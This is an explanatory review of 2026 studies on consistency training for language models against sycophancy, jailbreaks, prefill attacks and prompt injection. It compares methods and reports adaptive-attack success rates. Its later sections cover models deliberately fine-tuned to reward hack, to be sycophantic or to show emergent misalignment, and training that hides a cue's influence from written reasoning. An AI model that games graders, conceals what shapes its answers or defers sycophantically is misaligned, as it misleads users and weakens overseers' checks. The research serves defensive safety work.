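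### Matching attention patterns and MLP states

A transformer layer has two main parts. The attention part determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's representation separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty for each part.

- *Attention consistency training* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention patterns on the clean and wrapped prompts. Each pattern is a probability distribution over tokens, so the divergence applies directly.
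- *MLP consistency training* uses 1 − cos(h, h₀), where h and h₀ are the MLP's internal states on the wrapped and clean prompts. This is zero when they point in the same direction.

The attention-matching and MLP-matching penalties both average over all layers and the tokens that the prompts share. On sycophancy, averaged over five models, attention matching reduced the effect of cues not used in training to 1.9% of its original size, and MLP matching reduced it to 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT.

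Matching internal states failed on two other problems. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from them. BCT reduced the effect of these attacks to zero, but the losses for all three internal methods barely helped. This is probably because the model reads from left to right, so the tokens before the inserted words have the same internal states with or without them, and there is nothing to match.

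The other problem is that Gemma models start to write replies that resemble emotional distress when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT nearly eliminated such replies, but all three internal methods made them more common than in the untrained model. Gautam and colleagues conclude that internal matching suits cues placed around a single question, while BCT suits behaviour that develops over a whole reply or conversation.

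They also used Gemma 3 27B to test whether training on one problem helps with others. The first column gives the share of the sycophancy cues' original effect that remains after training. The second gives attack success rates, the third gives a distress score out of 10, and the fourth gives attack success rates minus the rate for direct requests. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Distress | Prefill attacks |
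|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLP matching on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on distress | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

BCT on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, but BCT on distress raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues explain that the distress training taught the model to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Surprisingly, BCT on jailbreaks did not reduce jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues had cut them from 76.4% to 11.0% on a Gemma 3 model of the same size, so the result must depend heavily on the training data and the attacks.

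### Reasoning models and adaptive attacks

Many newer models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. BCT has to train on all of this text. ACT needs only the tokens that the prompts share at the end, typically about six markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared the two methods on five reasoning models. They added a term for harmless prompts:

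total loss = loss on attack pairs + λ · loss on harmless prompts.

The second loss has the same form as the first, but the two prompts in each pair are identical, so it keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The tests covered jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in the data that a model has to process. Some tests used fixed attacks, and others used an *adaptive* attacker, a second model that learns by trial and error to defeat the particular defence. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, BCT did better against one set of fixed injections, while ACT did better against the adaptive attacker. The fixed injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT, and the adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. ACT held up better against adaptive injection on four of the five models, although neither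 method protected Gemma 4 E4B well.

ACT also did at least as well as BCT against adaptive jailbreaks, though it lowered MMLU scores by a few points. Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for jailbreaks, but they switched off Gemini's reasoning, used fixed attacks and had about ten times as many training pairs. Any of these differences might explain the different results. A defence can look strong until someone designs an attack for it, as happened with adversarial logit pairing.

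### Training on the model's own answers

In BCT, the model learns from answers it gave before training began. It never practises recovering from the mistakes it makes on wrapped prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by training on answers the model gives *during* training:

1. The student answers the wrapped prompt.
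2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and computes the probability it would have given to each token of the student's answer.
3. Training makes tokens less likely where the student's probability is higher than the teacher's, and more likely where it is lower.

The score for each token yₜ is

δₜ = ln p_student(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − ln p_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

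In the opening example, if the student answers "B", the score is ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79, and training makes B less likely. If it answers "A", the score is ln(0.40/0.90) = −0.81, and training makes A more likely. The average score, weighted by how often the student gives each answer, is 0.75. This is KL(student ‖ teacher), the reverse of the divergence in BCT. The penalty's weight λ was 2 for sycophancy and either 1 or 2 for jailbreaks.

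Across three models, the new method reduced how often the model gave the wrong answer the user had suggested, from an average of 15.4% to 8.1%. Fine-tuning on saved answers, as in BCT, reduced it to 11.2%. Some of these answers are ordinary mistakes that the model would make without a suggestion. The new method reduced the increase caused by the suggestion itself by 76–85%, and fine-tuning reduced it by 36–72%.

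Both methods stopped nearly all fixed jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker's average success rate was 97% against the untrained models, about 5% after BCT and close to zero after training on the model's own answers. The BCT figure comes from the paper's detailed results because the abstract and introduction give conflicting numbers. The gap between the methods came from the two Qwen models, where attacks still succeeded after BCT for roughly 12% and 4% of harmful requests. On GPT-OSS-20B the methods were about equally robust, but BCT caused many more unnecessary refusals.

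The new method also did less damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B against sycophancy lowered its scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while training on its own answers kept them within about 7 points of the original. The new method needs more computation because the student has to write new answers throughout training. For sycophancy, Han and colleagues report that three runs with the new method took about 48 hours, compared with about 2.5 hours for six fine-tuning runs.

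The teacher can also see more than the student, so that the student learns to supply missing information rather than ignore extra information. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to toddlers, and the student's did not. The student learned to raise such hazards unprompted. On new kinds of hazard, it outperformed a fine-tuned model for two of the three models tested and matched it for the third.

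### Matching how often the model follows a cue

All of these methods constrain more than the final answer. A clean answer never mentions the user's opinion, because the clean prompt doesn't contain it. Training a model to reproduce that answer also teaches it not to mention the cue, even if the cue still affects what it says. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a cue still changed the answer, models trained with BCT were much less likely to mention it than untrained models. This makes the written reasoning less useful to anyone checking it for undue influence.

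Their alternative, *rate matching*, compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If the model picks the suggested option at rate p on the wrapped prompt and p₀ on the clean one, the reward for each answer to the wrapped prompt is

reward = −(p − p₀) · (T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it does not. In the example, p = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.1, so an answer that follows the cue gets −0.20 and one that does not gets 0.30. Once the rates match, both rewards are zero. The target is 10% instead of zero because the model picks B that often anyway. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning says, so the model remains free to mention the cue.

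Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on much harder questions with this cue and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching lowered the average effect with GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching also largely preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, though GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often than before.

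Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed about 2,000. But rate matching required the model to answer each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it, a total of 16,384 answers.

The method also doesn't need a clean prompt, because it can pull the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average. This might make answers less sensitive to the order of the options, where BCT failed, but Imran and colleagues did not test this.

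### When correct answers are available

If the correct answers are known, training can reward them directly. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on two-option questions that included a made-up claim about what most people believe. The claim pointed to the right answer half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. The model was rewarded for a correct answer, with a bonus if the claim was misleading. It was penalised for a wrong answer, whether it had followed a misleading claim or gone against a correct one.

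On prompts containing misleading claims, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The model also became more resistant to kinds of cue it had not been trained on, such as irrelevant information. Unlike consistency training, this method can correct a wrong answer to the clean prompt, but it needs labelled questions.

How often the cue is right matters for consistency training too. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random so that the cue would carry no information. In the sycophancy data of Irpan and colleagues and of Han and colleagues, the user always suggested a wrong answer, so a model could fit the data by avoiding whatever the user suggests instead of judging the question independently. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) indicates that even a model that ignores the cue may not have learned which cues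 to trust.

### When outputs should change together

Ignoring a cue is only one way for answers to be consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general objective that covers many others. They define a function φ that scores a whole set of prompts and answers, with higher scores for more consistent sets, and train the model to maximise

task objective + λ · (average of φ over the model's answers).

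This is the objective from the first section with the sign reversed. Pres and colleagues also describe a strict version that allows only fully consistent models and another that pulls the model towards the nearest consistent distribution of answers. They keep the task objective in each case to rule out trivial solutions.

For sycophancy, φ is 0 if the answers to the clean and wrapped prompts mean the same and −1 if they do not. For other problems, such as labelling the bent street scene in the first section, the output should change to match the change in the input, a property called *equivariance*. In language, if a model learns that a shop now closes at five, its answer to "Can I buy bread there at six?" should change to no. A penalty that held this answer fixed would keep it out of date.

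Writing down the right relation can be difficult. Pres and colleagues' rule for factual consistency requires a model to give opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. But "The capital of France is Lyon" and "The capital of France is Nice" contradict each other and are both false, so the rule would penalise a model that correctly rejects both. It should penalise a model only for calling both statements true.

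The idea can be extended to a model's descriptions of itself. If a model says that it would refuse one request and accept another, a consistency check can test whether it does. Training could then change either the description or the behaviour to make them agree.

Political even-handedness combines both kinds of consistency. Replies about socialism and capitalism should differ in content but not in fairness or helpfulness. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, found that current models often treat opposing sides unequally, for example by criticising one freely and hedging about the other. They trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, using another language model as a judge to give one reward for balanced framing and another for direct, substantive help.

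A model rewarded only for balance can easily score well by being equally evasive about everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness can do so by writing propaganda for whichever side the user requests. Phan and colleagues therefore trained on both rewards, and set the balance reward to zero if the reply was useless. The table gives the results in per cent, alongside the best scores among the other models they tested.

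| Measure | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced framing | 20.9 | 61.5 | 47.4 |
| Helpfulness to both sides | 51.6 | 95.1 | 87.6 |
| Even-handedness on a separate public test | 82 | 98 | 91 |

The first two measures closely resemble the training rewards, although a different judge computed them. The third is stronger evidence because it uses prompts written by other researchers.

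The judge scored replies against examples rather than comparing the two replies in a pair directly. For each topic, Phan and colleagues generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning example, and the judge gave the highest reward to replies halfway between them. If one example is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts towards it, and the model learns to treat that biased midpoint as balanced.

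## Does consistency training teach language models what to ignore?

A user who says "I think the answer is B" is sometimes right. A model that can judge such suggestions will accept the correct ones and resist the wrong ones, while a model that ignores them will resist both. Consistency training could produce either model, and a test with only wrong suggestions can't show which one it produced.

### Correct and wrong cues

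In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four methods from the previous section (BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching) with both kinds of suggestion. They used each method to train Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Every training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them, or about one in five.

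All four methods made the models less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. Before training, a wrong suggestion changed a correct answer to the suggested one 49.0% of the time for Gemma and 55.5% for Llama. Training lowered these rates to between 9.1% and 25.7% for Gemma and between 4.2% and 35.0% for Llama.

To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues used questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training. They tried each question once with a cue naming the correct answer and once with a cue naming another wrong option. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models gave the suggested answer when the cue came before the options. The figures before training differ between methods because each method has its own set of such questions.

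| Model and method | Correct cue, before training | Correct cue, after | Wrong cue, before training | Wrong cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 | 6 | 57 | 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 | 9 | 58 | 4 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 66 | 12 | 59 | 8 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 61 | 11 | 56 | 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 | 24 | 57 | 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 | 18 | 57 | 15 |
| Llama, attention matching | 66 | 21 | 56 | 17 |
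| Llama, rate matching | 58 | 5 | 56 | 5 |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and the two drops never differed by more than seven points. The test is demanding because a bare suggestion looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A model can check the suggestion only against its existing knowledge, and it answers these questions incorrectly. Even the untrained models followed correct cues only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones. There was therefore little selectivity to lose, and training did not increase it.

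The training objectives explain much of this result. A model can satisfy all four penalties by ignoring the cue. The targets also come from the model's clean answers, which are often wrong. On 144 of the 239 questions with a correct cue, Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the cue, so BCT trained it to reject a correct suggestion.

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the targets for BCT. One version used the correct labels. It kept clean answers that were right, corrected wrong ones if the cue was right, and dropped the other questions. The table shows how far cue following fell on Gemma, in percentage points, averaged over several cue positions. The results for correct cues cover questions the model got wrong without a cue, and those for wrong cues cover questions it got right without one, because these are the questions on which each kind of cue could change the outcome.

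| Targets | Fall for correct cues | Fall for wrong cues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers (ordinary BCT) | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Clean answers, shifted towards the cue as if it were right 80% of the time | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| Clean answers, checked against the correct labels | 24.3 | 22.9 |

Both changes weakened the training as a whole without making it selective. Some of BCT's effect on Gemma didn't depend on the cue. Fine-tuning on the same clean answers with the cue removed produced two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. The same control made Llama follow cues more.

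### Moving the cue

The training prompts always put the cue before the question. To see whether the effect depended on this, Gupta and colleagues placed cues at four positions. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced wrong-cue following. A negative number means the model followed wrong cues more than before training.

| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
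|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, attention matching | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, rate matching | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

Late cues are stronger to begin with, but that doesn't explain why ACT reduces their effect less. Among cues that the untrained Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the options and 17% of the effect of cues placed after them.

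Only rate matching on Llama worked well at every position. Its apparent success on Gemma came mostly from a bias towards D, which the trained model answered on 54% of clean test questions. A model that answers D regardless of the cue appears to resist every cue that names another letter. Under a stricter count that corrects for this, rate matching removed only 18% of the cue's effect just after the options and 10% at the end.

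Training BCT with cues at all four positions extended its effect to cues at the end of the prompt on both models. But on Llama, it halved the effect for cues at the start, and the result was still not selective.

The models' internal workings suggest why the effect is so limited. Earlier work by the same researchers had identified a small group of *attention heads*, the parts of an attention layer that each draw information from other tokens, that carry cues to the answer. Some of these heads read the suggested letter, and others pass its influence on. Two experiments tested whether training had disabled this circuit:

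- **Patching.** On prompts where a cue still caused an error, the researchers applied activation patching to these heads alone. This corrected 60–91% of the errors in the trained models, compared with 82% in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama. Random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.
- **Swapping layers.** They copied the attention weights from one block of layers of a trained model into the original. For ACT and attention matching, either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the improvement. The block after it reproduced at most 8%.

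The circuit therefore still works after training. ACT and attention matching seem to reduce what reaches it, which may be why a cue in an unfamiliar position can still affect it. The layer swap couldn't test rate matching because that method also changes weights outside the attention layers.

The studies that introduced the four methods used only wrong cues and never moved the trained cue to a new position. On such a test, ACT on Llama looks like a near-complete success because it removes 93% of wrong-cue following. The test would not show that the model's rate of following correct cues also falls from 66% to 18%, or that the model is almost as easy to mislead as before when the cue comes last.

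These results cover two small models that answer without reasoning, although BCT and rate matching were designed for models that reason first. The direct comparison of correct and wrong cues was also unplanned. But Gupta and colleagues had predicted in writing that every method would make correct cues less effective, and this happened in every training run.

### Updating on good evidence

Ignoring a bare suggestion does little harm if the model still responds to real evidence. How much it should respond depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 90% on a two-option question, odds of 9 to 1, and a source then says B. If the source is right 80% of the time, the odds of A fall to 9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25, and the model should keep its answer with less confidence. If the source is right 95% of the time, they fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.47, and the model should switch.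 In general, the model should switch if the source's reliability exceeds its own confidence. It should ignore the source completely only if the source is right half the time.

Most experiments on this question reduce sycophancy by other methods, so they provide only indirect evidence about consistency training. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models. When a model answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the correct answer. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note.

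The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. The models yielded less often in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those, the model also became worse at using evidence on at least one of two measures, though sometimes by only a point or two. The largest loss was on a fact-checking dataset, where Llama 3.1 yielded 32.9 points less often but also corrected its errors 53.7 points less often. The same model improved on both resisting pressure and using evidence when the questions were about obscure people and things. Training for both goals together still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

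The two behaviours also occur together in commercial models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted a claim from the user and the same claim from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 appeared much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting 21% of the user's claims compared with 78%, but it also adopted far fewer of the reliable source's claims, 27% compared with 98%. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to the reliable source.

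Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. In line with this, telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference to how often it followed the user's false belief. They also looked for weights that support sycophancy in two open models and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. This made the models less sycophantic and barely changed their general abilities, but it also made them less willing to accept valid corrections from experts, reference works and tools.

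A training objective can cause this problem if it doesn't take reliability into account. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare assertions and accept claims that came with a reason, whether or not the source was reliable. When they increased the weight on accepting claims from 0 to 2, the rate at which the model accepted reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but the rate at which it rejected sources no more accurate than chance fell from 85% to 0%. Before this training, the rates were 67% and 52%, so the original model distinguished the two kinds of source better than most of the trained versions did.

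They then wrote each source's reliability into the prompt and trained the model on the switching rule above. With DPO, its decisions were right 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct replies reached only 50%. BCT also fine-tunes a model on target replies, so better targets alone may not make it selective. But the task was artificial, and the DPO-trained model relied on the reliability figure in the source's message instead of a separate record of the source's accuracy. The training also required knowing the right decision in each case, which consistency training does not.

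### Consistency training on models that misbehave

The other risk is that consistency training reinforces bad behaviour already present in the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests this on 108 models, with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, that Africa and Mani (2026) had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking* is exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
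- *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training, here on risky financial advice.
- The *spurious correlation* models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.
- The *sycophancy* models confirmed a user's wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods and measured how often each model misbehaved before and after each one. The table shows the average percentage-point change in misbehaviour under ACT and BCT, and the share of the 20 runs in which misbehaviour fell.

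| Behaviour | ACT, change | ACT, runs that improved | BCT, change | BCT, runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

The increase in sycophancy is statistically clear for ACT but not for BCT, and neither result for spurious correlations is distinguishable from chance.

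Damage to the models may partly explain even the clear results. After ACT and BCT, average scores on MMLU were 28.2% and 25.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. After the other five methods they were about 52%. A model that has lost most of its abilities is less able to exploit a grader, and may be more likely to accept a user's arithmetic because it can't do the calculation itself.

### Selection or a shift in the training data?

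The other five methods have the model write new answers and then fine-tune it on them. Some generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, such as the one the model finds most probable. Africa and Mani prove when this kind of selection makes misbehaviour more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. An answer chosen as the best of k independent candidates is misaligned with probability

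E[η(highest of k scores)],

compared with E[η(s)] for a single answer. If η rises with the score, selection increases misbehaviour, and more candidates make it worse. If η falls, selection reduces misbehaviour, and if η is flat, selection has no effect.

Suppose half of all answers score high and half score low. Suppose also that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A single answer is then misaligned 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three answers is a low-scoring one only if all three score low, which happens one time in eight. Picking the highest-scoring of three therefore gives a misaligned answer 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5% of the time.

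In the experiments, η usually varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection should have made little difference, yet misbehaviour often changed a lot. Generating more candidates didn't strengthen the effect on reward hacking either. When the model graded its own answers, training on a single candidate reduced reward hacking the most, and with eight candidates the reduction disappeared.

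Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training data. The generated answers differ as a group from what the misbehaving model would normally write, and fine-tuning moves the model towards them whichever candidate is kept. As a control, they fine-tuned models on a single self-generated answer to each prompt, produced by always taking the most probable next token, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points on average and in 70% of runs, more than with three of the five methods.

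Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points with four of the five methods. Africa and Mani attribute this increase to selection and refinement. The evidence is weaker here, because only one method differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison, and most of the methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did. The explanation also fits poorly with their theory. The curves for sycophancy were nearly flat too, so choosing the highest-scoring answer should have had little effect. The theorem doesn't cover the method with the largest increase, which asks the model to revise a draft.

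### Why earlier studies succeeded

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with both ACT and BCT. Africa and Mani point out that those experiments began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually good. With a fixed clean target, perfect training would make the model misbehave as often on wrapped prompts as on clean ones. If a model misbehaves on 60% of wrapped prompts and 10% of clean ones, training would lower the wrapped rate to 10%, but if the clean rate were 80%, training would raise the wrapped rate to 80%. A developer can therefore measure the clean rate first to see whether training is likely to reduce misbehaviour on wrapped prompts or increase it.

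This explanation only partly fits the sycophancy experiment. In Africa and Mani's example, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 in the clean prompt. In the wrapped prompt, the user says they think it is 14 and asks whether this is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so the answer to it can be wrong but not sycophantic. The two prompts also contain different questions, unlike the pairs in the earlier studies.

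A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both fine-tuned to be sycophantic, gives some support to the idea that the starting model matters. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the version built on the base model, which had learned only to predict text. In the version built on the instruction-tuned model, which had been trained to be a helpful assistant, sycophancy fell by an average of 0.2 points. These averages cover only the five methods that generate new answers, so they don't show that instruction tuning protects a model from the effects of ACT or BCT.

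### The limits of artificially misaligned models

Deliberately training a model to misbehave gives researchers a known starting point, but the result may not resemble misbehaviour that develops by accident. The sycophancy models learned their habit from about 20 arithmetic examples, repeated ten times, in which the user was always right and the model confirmed it. Such a habit might respond differently to further training than one formed over millions of conversations. Africa and Mani also left models that failed to learn the intended misbehaviour out of their results.

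They suggest that consistency training removes behaviours that vary from one answer to the next, such as reward hacking, and strengthens uniform ones, such as sycophantic agreement with the user. To test this, they compared the answers of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this measures disagreement between two models, not how much one model's behaviour changes when its prompt does.

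Model size may also matter. Africa and Mani tested 70-billion-parameter models with only the five answer-generating methods. In these models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Larger models may exploit graders more consistently, which would make the behaviour harder to remove, but ten runs are too few to establish the cause. None of the experiments included a model that deliberately hides its aims. Africa and Mani expect such deception to be coherent, and they say consistency training tends to strengthen coherent behaviour.
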